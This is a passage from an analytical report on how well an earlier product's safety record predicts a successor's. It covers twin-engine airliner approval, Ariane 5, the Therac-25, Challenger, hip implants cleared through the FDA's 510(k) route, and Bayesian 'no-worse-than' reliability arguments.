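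Such rates depend on very few events. The review lists two Pratt & Whitney shutdowns before that engine's peak, which implies about 110,000 engine-hours. An engine with twice the permitted rate would have had an 18 percent chance of two or fewer shutdowns in that time. Both of the listed shutdowns involved a plastic shipping cap that mechanics had left in an oil line, the first time while fitting an upgrade. If they had made this mistake on both engines of one aircraft, the assumption that engines fail independently would have been wrong.

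Engineers also found significant design problems in all three engine types after approval. Some might have caused shutdowns if mechanics had not found them by chance. Mechanics investigating an oil leak on a Rolls-Royce engine, for example, found fuel leaking from a cracked weld. For about two years the FAA worried that the early method had failed to catch such faults. It concluded that Boeing, the engine makers and regulators had managed these faults successfully by correcting each one quickly.

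The ground tests had produced warnings of many of these faults. When engineers took the test engines apart, they noted parts in unusual condition but classed them as minor deviations. Parts in similar condition later caused shutdowns and diversions. The FAA thought a more thorough inspection could have revealed most of the early failures. In 2003 it required engineers to take test engines apart completely and analyse anything abnormal. It also changed the purpose of the flight tests from demonstrating reliability to showing that the aircraft could cope with long flights and diversions.

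Boeing's new generation of 737s had a worse start. Boeing asked for early approval with fewer flight tests than the 777, and the FAA refused. But the FAA agreed to consider approval for 120-minute diversions after 15,000 engine-hours, partly because the aircraft was derived from older 737s with an exceptionally reliable record. Tests went well, and by April 1998 the fleet had flown the 15,000 engine-hours without a shutdown.

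The first shutdown came on 9 May, before the FAA had finished its assessment, and four more followed by the end of June. The shutdown rate reached 0.085 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the limit of 0.05. Airlines were adding aircraft so quickly that new failures appeared faster than engineers could correct the known ones. The FAA approved the aircraft about a year after it entered service, when the fleet had accumulated over 300,000 engine-hours and the rate had fallen to 0.020.

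An engine with a true rate of 0.085 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would have a 28 percent chance of completing 15,000 hours without one. Yet the combined method still requires only 15,000 hours. The agency answered in the Federal Register that even if it had approved the 737 before the first shutdown, Boeing's problem reports would have let it order corrections or withdraw approval in time.

### How much the tests replaced

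The 777's engines did roughly as well as Boeing predicted, but the FAA did not attribute this to the tests alone. It wrote that the design work and testing "do not assure" the same reliability as a service record. The design work and testing produced an engine good enough for regulators to manage its remaining faults in service. The early method therefore moved part of the learning from before approval to after it, when the planes were already carrying passengers across oceans.

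That was a reasonable risk because engine shutdowns are fairly frequent and usually harmless. Engineers knew from long experience many of the ways jet engines fail. If their prediction had been badly wrong, extra shutdowns would probably have revealed it within a year or two, and most of those aircraft would have landed safely on the other engine. The 777 fleet was also small at first, which gave engineers time to make corrections.

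The case provides much less evidence that tests can predict very rare events. To confirm directly that a twin loses both engines no more than once in 420 million flight hours, a fleet would have to fly about 1.25 billion hours without a double engine failure. Counting single shutdowns takes far less time but provides little information about causes that affect both engines. In January 2008, ice restricted the fuel supply to both engines of a British Airways 777 as it approached Heathrow. They lost power within seconds of each other, and the aircraft came down just short of the runway. Everyone survived, but the engines' low shutdown rate had not indicated this risk.

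## When has an earlier product's record misled?

An accurate record can still lead engineers to trust a successor that fails. The Ariane 5 rocket inherited proven guidance software, but nobody had tested the software on the new rocket's flight path. Before the Therac-25 overdoses and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, people overlooked near misses or explained them away. The regulator compared new metal-on-metal hip implants with older designs without establishing how well the older ones had worked.

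### Ariane 5's guidance software

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course about 40 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. Their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

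The fault lay in a function that Ariane 5 did not need. Before launch, this function aligns the unit by working out which way is down and which way is north. On Ariane 4, engineers left it running for 50 seconds from just before lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart the countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more to realign the unit. They did this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but its engineers kept the function. The board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

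During the first 40 seconds of flight, the function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the number grew in proportion to velocity, for example, a peak of 10,000 on Ariane 4 would have become 50,000 on Ariane 5. The conversion failed about 37 seconds after ignition, and both the active unit and its backup shut down, as their specification required. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

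Engineers had considered this kind of error and identified seven variables that might exceed the format. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. They believed that the velocity variable either could not grow that large or had a wide margin. This was true on Ariane 4, whose trajectory could not bring the variable up to the limit, so no number of successful Ariane 4 flights would have exposed the problem. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

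A ground test would have exposed the fault. Engineers could have fed the unit artificial signals matching Ariane 5's predicted flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. They ran many simulations of the whole flight, but with software models in place of the real units. In 1992 the project had dropped a plan to include the units, partly because they counted as already qualified and partly because the artificial signals would have been less precise. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still saw a definite risk in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated critical equipment for a different rocket.

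Reviewers could also have found the problem on paper by listing the values that the software assumed and comparing them with the new trajectory. The board recommended such a review for all the flight software. It conceded that reviewers on a programme of this size handle thousands of problems, and that errors of this type are not easy to detect. But it criticised the project for treating software as correct until shown to be at fault, and recommended assuming that it is faulty until shown to be correct. A long run of successful flights makes it easy to assume that software is correct.

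### The Therac-25's inherited software

The Therac-20, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, had software that repeatedly failed without hurting anyone. Its successor, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government records.

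Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) worked with a French partner on the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Each added a computer to an older machine that hospitals had already used without one. The computer was a convenience, and independent circuits and mechanical interlocks still prevented a dangerous beam. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and did not keep all the protective hardware. It also reused program routines from both earlier machines.

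The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger. This beam hit a target to produce X-rays, which a filter then spread and weakened. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, the patient would receive an overdose.

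In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a change made during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but other settings stayed as they were for X-rays. The patient was due to receive 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose. Later simulations suggested he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, and he died five months later. In April, the same error gave another patient at the clinic a fatal overdose.

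Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then looked for the fault in his centre's Therac-20. The machine had been blowing fuses and tripping breakers since it arrived, sometimes three times a week when new students were learning to use it, and then not for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the same software error, but the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off.

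A machine with a protective circuit overdoses a patient only if the software issues a dangerous command and the circuit fails to block it. If the software issues ten dangerous commands a year and the circuit misses one in 100,000, the machine will overdose a patient about once in 10,000 years. Without the circuit, it would do so ten times a year. The Therac-20's lack of injuries was therefore evidence about the software and circuits together, but very weak evidence about the software alone.

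AECL nonetheless relied on past experience to leave any remaining programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis, on the grounds that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. The analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

The Therac-25's own record was also incomplete. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure. It modified the machines and claimed this had reduced the hazard by at least five orders of magnitude. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later reported a patient's burns, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. A physicist at the hospital wrote afterwards that the claimed improvement was one reason the staff had not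 suspected the machine. Hospitals were not required to report such incidents at the time. According to a GAO study that Leveson and Turner cite, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew of fewer than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals.

AECL might have found the Tyler fault if it had asked Therac-20 users why their fuses blew, or counted how often the protective circuits intervened before it decided to omit them from the Therac-25. But its quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. This check would not have prevented every overdose, because the last one, at Yakima in January 1987, came from a different software fault. The causes of the first three remain uncertain. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about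 how AECL developed the software is incomplete.

Keeping the hardware interlocks would probably have protected patients from both known faults. Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove such interlocks when they add computer control. They also warn that reused software can make a new system more dangerous, and that a clean and simple rewrite may be safer.

### Challenger's eroded seals

At NASA, by contrast, officials knew about the near misses and took comfort from them. The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. After several flights, engineers found that gas had eroded the rings or leaked past them. The shuttle had returned safely each time, and officials cited those flights when they approved later ones. On 28 January 1986 a joint failed, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven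 people aboard.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes how officials treated erosion as a sign of safety. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only after engineers cut it to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

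Engineers normally include a safety factor to allow for unexpected loads or flaws. A bridge with a safety factor of three may be able to carry three times its expected load. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, Feynman argued, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, so nobody could be confident that the next flight would not erode a ring three times as deeply. NASA had a formula for predicting the depth, but some of the data points it was based on were twice the predicted value and others were half.

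The record of other rockets also gave reason to worry. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 24. Feynman thought one in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might reduce it to one in 100. Even at one in 100, the shuttle's two boosters would create a risk of about one in 50 per flight. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and cited the high success rate of crewed flights as a reason to prefer engineering judgement to statistics. Feynman pointed out that they were also relying on the record of past flights.

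Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's 25th mission. Even if the risk of disaster had been one in 50 per flight, the program would have had a 62 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. Those flights showed with 95 percent confidence only that the risk was below about one in eight. Yet NASA's managers put it at one in 100,000, a rate at which NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Its working engineers put the risk nearer one in 100.

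A record can also look better than it is when officials narrow the definition of failure, as NASA's did for the main engines. The FAA counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA had found cracks in one engine after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and made that the limit for using the blades. The rule it had originally adopted required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the permitted time. Officials defended the new limit by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

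Feynman read the same engines' history more cautiously. They had had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half and three in the second. He gave the engineers credit for the improvement, but thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this implied a risk of about one in 500 per engine per mission, compared with the one in 100,000 that NASA's managers again claimed.

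The danger would have been clearer if NASA had treated any erosion as a seal failure and stopped flying until engineers could explain it. An agency that grounded complex vehicles for all unexpected wear would seldom fly, but this erosion affected a seal whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and it varied for reasons nobody understood. Feynman thought officials gradually relaxed the criteria because engineers often could not work fast enough to meet strict ones and keep to the launch schedule.

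Feynman found a better approach in the shuttle's flight software team. A separate group tested each new version as if it were a sceptical customer, and treated any error it found as serious even though it had harmed nobody. Managers had recently suggested cutting these expensive tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the programme. Feynman urged NASA to resist the suggestion, because even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

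### Hip implants and the 510(k) route

The FDA required only a premarket notification before AECL could sell the Therac-25 in the United States. In this procedure, usually called the 510(k) route after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer must establish that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Nearly all US medical devices go through this procedure, including most that use AI, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

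The older device is called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use and either the same technological characteristics or differences that raise no new kinds of safety question. If the characteristics differ, the manufacturer must also provide evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, and that device may have too, back to devices sold before the current system began in 1976. Most high-risk devices instead need premarket approval, in which the FDA reviews evidence about the device itself.

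Substantial equivalence is a claim that a new device is similar to an earlier one, called the predicate. If patients did badly with the predicate, they are likely to do badly with a close copy too. Anyone relying on the predicate's record first needs to find out what happened to the patients who received it.

The Articular Surface Replacement (ASR), a hip implant made by DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, is one case in which an earlier product's record misled. In a metal-on-metal hip, a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. Designs with a large ball were expected to wear less and dislocate less often, and surgeons implanted more than a million metal-on-metal hips worldwide, according to *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*. DePuy introduced the ASR in 2003 in two versions, one that resurfaced the patient's own joint and one, the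 ASR XL, that replaced the whole hip. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* reports that both reached the European market through a similar claim of equivalence. The FDA did not approve the resurfacing version, but it cleared the ASR XL through the 510(k) route.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced 95 predecessors of the implant. They noted that a manufacturer could claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices as well as to whole ones. A new hip might therefore combine a cup and a ball that had never been used together, and a review of each part could miss a problem in the combination, as with the 737 MAX. Ardaugh and colleagues also objected that many predecessors had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that doctors had stopped using some of them because of poor results.

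Small differences can add up along such a chain. Suppose each new hip has a ball 2 millimetres wider than the last, and reviewers decide that the difference raises no new safety question. After ten clearances the ball will have grown from 28 to 48 millimetres, and no reviewer will have had to compare the last hip with the first. Similarly, if each device fails 10 percent more often than its predecessor, which would be hard to notice, ten steps will raise a 4 percent failure rate to more than 10 percent.

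As the ASR's metal surfaces wore against each other, they released tiny particles of cobalt and chromium, which can inflame the surrounding tissue. *Framing the failure of medical implants* reports that some patients had unexplained pain, while others had a failing hip but no pain. Australia's joint replacement registry, which records operations and later repairs, began reporting high rates of repeat surgery in 2007. According to registry data cited in *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty*, 10.9 percent of ASR resurfacings needed repeat surgery within five years, compared with 4 percent of other resurfacings. These figures do not cover the ASR XL, the version sold in the United States. DePuy recalled both versions in 2010. In May 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how patients were faring, according to Pew Charitable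 Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

Repeat surgery is common enough to measure directly, unlike catastrophic failure on an airliner. If surgeons had followed 300 patients with the ASR and 300 with other resurfacings for five years, they could have expected about 33 repeat operations in the first group and 12 in the second. Such a study would have delayed the implant by years. Checking how often the predicates had needed replacement would have been quicker, but it could not have revealed a fault new to the ASR.

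Missing evidence is a problem for other implants too. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the predecessors of 77 meshes, which support weakened tissue. It identified 11 ancestors that had each led to more than 100 later devices. Two predated the 1976 system, and the FDA's database had no summary for another six, although the law required one. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without giving details and presented no clinical data.

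### Do recalled predecessors lead to recalled devices?

According to Infection Control Today, a manufacturer can use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate, provided the FDA has not ordered the device's removal and no court has found it misbranded.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied 156 devices that had reached the market through the 510(k) route and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. The FDA reserves Class I for products that are reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 (44 percent) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall. Becker's Hospital Review wrongly applied the 44 percent figure to all devices authorised through the route. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical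 devices* reports that only 4.3 percent of cleared devices relied on a predicate with an ongoing recall.

Kadakia and colleagues matched predicates that had Class I recalls with predicates that did not, then compared the devices that relied on them. Devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall themselves (95 percent confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4). A second study, published the same day, used a broader measure and found a smaller effect. MedTech Dive reported that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81 percent more likely than average to be recalled. Devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled.

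A recalled predicate does not necessarily have a bad design. The manufacturer may have corrected the fault, and the successor then benefits from the lesson, as new airliners do. Some kinds of device are also recalled more often than others. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that 6.2 percent of plastic surgery devices cleared between 2008 and 2023 were recalled, compared with 11.4 percent of other 510(k) devices. Matching similar devices can reduce the effect of such differences but may not remove it.

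Whatever the mechanism, a predecessor's record appears to contain useful information about its successor, which supports the reasoning behind actuarial assessment. The 510(k) route is weak because it lets a manufacturer rely on a predecessor without showing that the predecessor had a good record.

### The case for the 510(k) route

A 510(k) submission must demonstrate that a device is "as safe and effective" as one legally on the market, according to the FDA, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review. This standard is demanding if the older device works well, and it spares manufacturers from repeating clinical trials for every small revision. The scoping review cites evidence that premarket approval costs more and takes longer, as well as researchers' warnings that strict requirements could limit innovation.

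Devices cleared through the route made up a smaller share of serious recalls than of new devices. They accounted for 80 of 113 recalls in the most serious category between 2005 and 2009, or 71 percent, according to a count summarised in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*. Roughly 99 percent of the new devices that the FDA cleared or approved between 2003 and 2007 had taken the route.

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* compared devices authorised through each route between 2008 and 2017. Within nine years, 0.9 percent of devices cleared through the 510(k) route had a Class I recall, compared with 5.8 percent of those with premarket approval. The FDA generally reserves premarket approval for riskier devices, such as those that keep patients alive, so the difference does not show that the 510(k) route is safer. The 0.9 percent figure does suggest that most cleared devices never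 have a serious recall. Even if having a recalled predicate multiplied that risk by 6.4, it would still be under 6 percent.

Premarket approval also has weaknesses. Rita Redberg, who co-wrote the study of the ASR's ancestry, told UCSF (2013) that even this stricter process does not always involve randomised trials, which she wants for high-risk devices. Manufacturers can also change an approved device through supplements to the original approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28 percent higher risk of recall. The changes may have caused some of those recalls, or complicated devices may need more supplements and more recalls.

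Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reported in August that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the previous decade had serious recalls. The researchers found no consistent features that would have identified these devices in advance, and called for closer monitoring after approval. But monitoring takes time to work, as Australia's registry first reported the ASR's high rate of repeat surgery four years after DePuy introduced it, and DePuy took another three years to recall it.

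## How much confidence can be carried from the old system to the new one?

Several industries let a new or changed system into service if it is no worse than the one before. The FDA applies such a rule in its test of substantial equivalence. French railway law also requires a changed system to be at least as safe as it was before, a rule engineers call "globally at least equivalent". Neither rule specifies how reliable an assessor may then assume the new system to be, or what follows if the assessor is only fairly sure that it is no worse. Statisticians have worked out answers to both questions, and in most of these answers, doubt about the change matters far more than the length of the old record.

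### What "proven in use" requires

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, lets manufacturers cite past operation as evidence, which is called a "proven in use" argument. This argument rests on the same assumption as the formula e^(−λT), that failures arrive at random and at a constant rate. A program always does the same thing when it gets the same inputs, but Schäbe and Braband (2015) explain in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that the inputs supply the randomness. If a program contains rare, unrelated faults and the mix of inputs that triggers them stays steady, its failures look like random events.

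The argument therefore fails if the program or its mix of inputs changes. Schäbe and Braband require similar units, similar environments and complete records of failures and operating hours, as the aviation standard DO-178C does for software service history. They conclude that a component usually counts as a different one after a bug fix.

The standard grades safety functions in four levels. For the lowest, it requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which is enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate of such failures is below one per 100,000 hours. Schäbe and Braband estimate that all the Therac-25 machines together had run for about 50,000 hours before the first overdose, which would have been far too few for the lowest level even without a dangerous failure. The estimate is rough, since they had to guess how heavily hospitals used the machines and counted each treatment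 as an hour.

EN 50129, a European railway standard, recommends a million hours and at least two years of operating experience for the two highest safety integrity levels. A million hours without failure shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below one per 330,000 hours or so. Most of the evidence that a highly critical function is safe must therefore come from other sources.

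Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, say that IEC 61508 is stricter still, because it requires an identical system under identical conditions of use. They think one could reasonably call this too Draconian. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, only a little less so, and it is difficult to work out how much less.

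### Treating old and new systems as one family

Nuclear analysts have used a two-stage Bayesian model to combine the records of several systems. They treat the systems as coming from a single process that produces reliable and unreliable ones in unknown proportions. They estimate those proportions from the old systems' records and treat the new system as the next product of the same process.

Suppose a supplier's reactor protection systems come in only two kinds. Good ones fail once in 100,000 demands and poor ones once in 1,000. The supplier has built ten, and all of them turned out to be good. An analyst who began with no opinion about the proportions can use the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a developer's past successes, which gives the eleventh system an 11/12 chance of being good. Its expected probability of failure on demand is then

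11/12 × 1/100,000 + 1/12 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/10,800

Nine-tenths of this comes from the one-in-twelve chance that the new system is poor.

Real systems come in more than two kinds, so the analyst has to assign a probability to every possible spread of reliabilities. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, doubt that anyone can do this realistically for several systems at once. They also doubt that the systems are usually alike enough. For example, even if a manufacturer may have sold similar protection systems to different industries, differences between those systems or their uses can make one system's record a poor guide to another's.

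The model also leaves out how closely the new system is related to each earlier one, which engineers often know. If they built the new system by correcting three faults in the tenth system's program, the model would treat it as no more closely related to the tenth system than to the other nine.

### The no-worse-than claim

Littlewood and colleagues begin with the relationship between one old system and its replacement. They call the old system A and the new one B. Both meet the same requirements and work in the same conditions, as when a nuclear plant replaces its emergency shutdown system. The assessor then makes a no-worse-than claim, which is that with probability c, B's probability of failure on demand is no higher than A's:

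P(B ≤ A) = c

Suppose the assessor knows A's probability of failure exactly, and call it pA. If the claim is true, B fails with a probability of at most pA. If it is false, the claim puts no limit on how bad B might be, and a cautious assessor has to allow that B fails every time. B's expected probability of failure is therefore at most

c × pA + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − pA)c

Suppose the old system fails once in 10,000 demands. An assessor who is 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse can claim only that its expected probability of failure is at most about 0.1, a thousand times the old system's. At 99.9 percent confidence, the bound is about 0.0011, still eleven times the old system's.

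Almost all of this bound comes from doubt about the change. Even if A never failed, an assessor who was 90 percent sure that B is no worse than A would still get a bound of 0.1. The assessor would have to be about 99.99 percent sure for this doubt to add no more to the bound than A's own record does.

No engineer seriously expects a one-in-ten chance that a new shutdown system never works, and a single test would expose such a system. So suppose that other evidence, such as one of Strigini's backup claims, rules out anything worse than one failure in 1,000 demands. The last term of the bound is then (1 − c) × 0.001, and the result is much more useful:

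| Confidence that B is no worse (c) | Bound with no limit on B | Bound if B fails at most once in 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.10009 | 0.00019 |
| 99 percent | 0.0101 | 0.00011 |
| 99.9 percent | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |

At 90 percent confidence, the limit reduces the bound about 500-fold, to less than twice A's own figure. The evidence behind it can be quite modest, because about 3,000 test demands without a failure would support one failure in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. (The table assumes that the limit is certain.)

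The same arithmetic works for failure rates. The old engine control unit lost both channels once in 5 million hours. Suppose the assessor is 99 percent sure that the new processor makes the unit no worse, and other evidence rules out a rate above one failure in 100,000 hours. The new unit's expected rate is then at most one failure in about 3.4 million hours. If the assessor is only 90 percent sure, the limit is one failure in about 850,000 hours.

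### Adding tests of the new system

An assessor will normally have some tests of B as well. Bayes' theorem can combine the test results with earlier beliefs, but it needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every failure rate the system might have. Few assessors can justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference, which *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* set out in 2011, requires only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The assessor considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the worst answer after the tests.

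Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a program fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, and has no further opinion. The program then passes 1,000 tests. The worst prior puts the remaining 10 percent on a program that fails about once in 880 demands, which is bad enough to matter but still has about a one-in-three chance of passing all 1,000 tests. A program that always fails is not the worst case, because the first test would have exposed it. After the tests, the expected probability of failure is no more than 0.00014, compared with 0.1 before them.

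Littlewood and colleagues extended this method to an old system, A, and its replacement, B. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99 percent confident that A fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and 90 percent confident that B is no worse than A. Before any tests of B, the bound on its expected probability of failure is 0.11. Ten tests without a failure reduce the bound to about 0.005, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.00104.

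After that, further successes barely lower the bound, and no number of them can bring it below 0.001, even if the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. The assessor has said only that A probably fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The worst prior therefore gives zero probability to any lower failure rate, and evidence cannot raise a probability of zero.

To get past this limit, the assessor has to say how likely it is that A was much better than the minimum. In another example, the assessor believes there is a 50 percent chance that A has no faults. With 90 percent confidence that B is no worse, there is at least a 40 percent chance that B is also fault-free. After 10,000 successful tests, the bound falls to 0.000037, and it keeps falling as the successes continue. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites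 later work that uses the same kind of belief when there is little data since a change. Such a belief is easier to defend for a simple shutdown program than for a large program.

### Why the old system's odds are too generous

Suppose the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. Littlewood and colleagues prove that giving B the same prior as A and updating it with B's own tests is optimistic, even though it seems cautious.

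Suppose the old and new systems are each equally likely to be bad (failing once in 100 demands) or good (failing once in 10,000). If the new system passes 1,000 tests, the assessor can practically rule out that it is bad, because a bad system would almost never pass them all. The new system's expected probability of failure is then about 0.0001 per demand.

But B might improve on A only if A was bad. Suppose B fails once in 1,000 demands if A was bad, and once in 10,000 if A was good. This B is never worse than A and may be ten times better, but the improvement also makes its remaining faults harder to find. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests, so the tests can no longer rule out the worse possibility. After the tests, B's expected probability of failure is 0.00036, more than three times the figure calculated using A's odds.

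The size of the error depends on the number of tests. In the most detailed scenario that Littlewood and colleagues consider, A's failure probability is spread over a range averaging about one in 1,000, and B is certainly no worse than A. If B passes 10,000 tests, using A's distribution for B gives a failure probability of about one in 12,000, while the worst case is one in 7,200. After 100,000 passed tests, the figures are about one in 112,000 and one in 38,000.

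### When a better old record lowers confidence

Regulators often want a level of confidence instead of an average, such as 95 percent confidence that B fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Salako and colleagues found that confidence in such a claim about B first rises as A's failure-free record grows and then, strangely, falls. In one of their examples, where the assessor is 95 percent sure that B is no worse than A, confidence in B peaks when A has completed 460 million runs without failure.

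Suppose the assessor has narrowed the possibilities for the old system, A, and the new system, B, to two. There is a 95 percent chance that both are good and fail once in a million demands, and a 5 percent chance that A is perfect and B is unacceptable. A then completes 3 million demands without failure. A good system has about a 5 percent chance of doing that, and a perfect one is certain to. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that B is good falls from 95 percent to just under 49 percent.

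This follows from what the assessor said, although it looks absurd. B is probably no worse than A, but it may still be worse in just those cases where A is exceptionally good. This worry can be reasonable if different teams built the two systems. A newer development method may usually produce the better system, but the old team may have done unusually well, and the better A's record, the more likely this is.

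If B is A with a safety monitor added, any demand on which both A and the monitor fail would also have made A fail on its own, so B should be at least as safe as A, however safe A is. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call this unconditional improvement, meaning that the assessor is equally sure that B is no worse than A whatever A's true failure rate. They show that the paradox then disappears, so a longer record of safe operation for A never reduces confidence in B.

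Before B has run at all, confidence in it cannot exceed confidence in the change, however long A's record is. If the assessor is 95 percent sure of the change, and the goal for both systems was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, even an unlimited failure-free record for A would give only 95 percent confidence that B meets a requirement of one in 1,000. If the assessor would have been 80 percent confident without A's record, then after B passes 1,000 tests, confidence is 98 percent with that record and 91 percent without it. After 3,000 tests, both figures are above 98 percent.

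The old record is therefore most valuable early in the new system's life. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that, in theory, a regulator who required only 95 percent confidence could even let B start without operational tests. The decision would then depend entirely on the assessor's judgement of the change.

### Carrying a record into new conditions

The same mathematics applies if the system stays the same and its operating conditions change. The no-worse-than claim is then that the new conditions are no harder on the system than the old ones. Littlewood and colleagues cite Ariane 5 as a case where people wrongly believed this about a reused guidance unit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) covers both a new version of a self-driving car and the same car in a new environment, and allows for a few failures in the record.

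*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The car and the roads stay the same, but the weather, light and traffic differ. Difficult scenarios make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving.

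One example assumes 90 percent confidence that a car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. It also assumes 80 percent confidence, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. The question is how confident an assessor can then be that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000.

In one analysis, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 from winter raises confidence from 84 percent to about 90 percent. Further winter driving adds little because the assumed confidences limit how much it can help.

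The exchange rate is only a rough guide. By the paper's figures, the 200 summer scenarios raised confidence by about four percentage points and the 1,000 winter ones by more than five, which suggests that the winter driving was worth more than 120 summer scenarios. The 90 percent figure is also a judgement, because a smaller share of difficult scenarios supports the belief that summer is no worse but does not determine how probable it is. Summer may also bring hazards that nobody listed as difficult, such as more cyclists.

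The example does not cover software updates, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave for future work. An assessor who wanted to apply the winter record to an updated car would need a separate claim that the new software is no worse than the old.

### Where the assessor's confidence could come from

In 2020, Littlewood et al. knew of no case in which an assessor had quantified their confidence that a new system was no worse than the old one, and they chose the values in their own examples arbitrarily. They and Salako et al. suggest several sources for a real value, some of which concern the two systems more directly than others.

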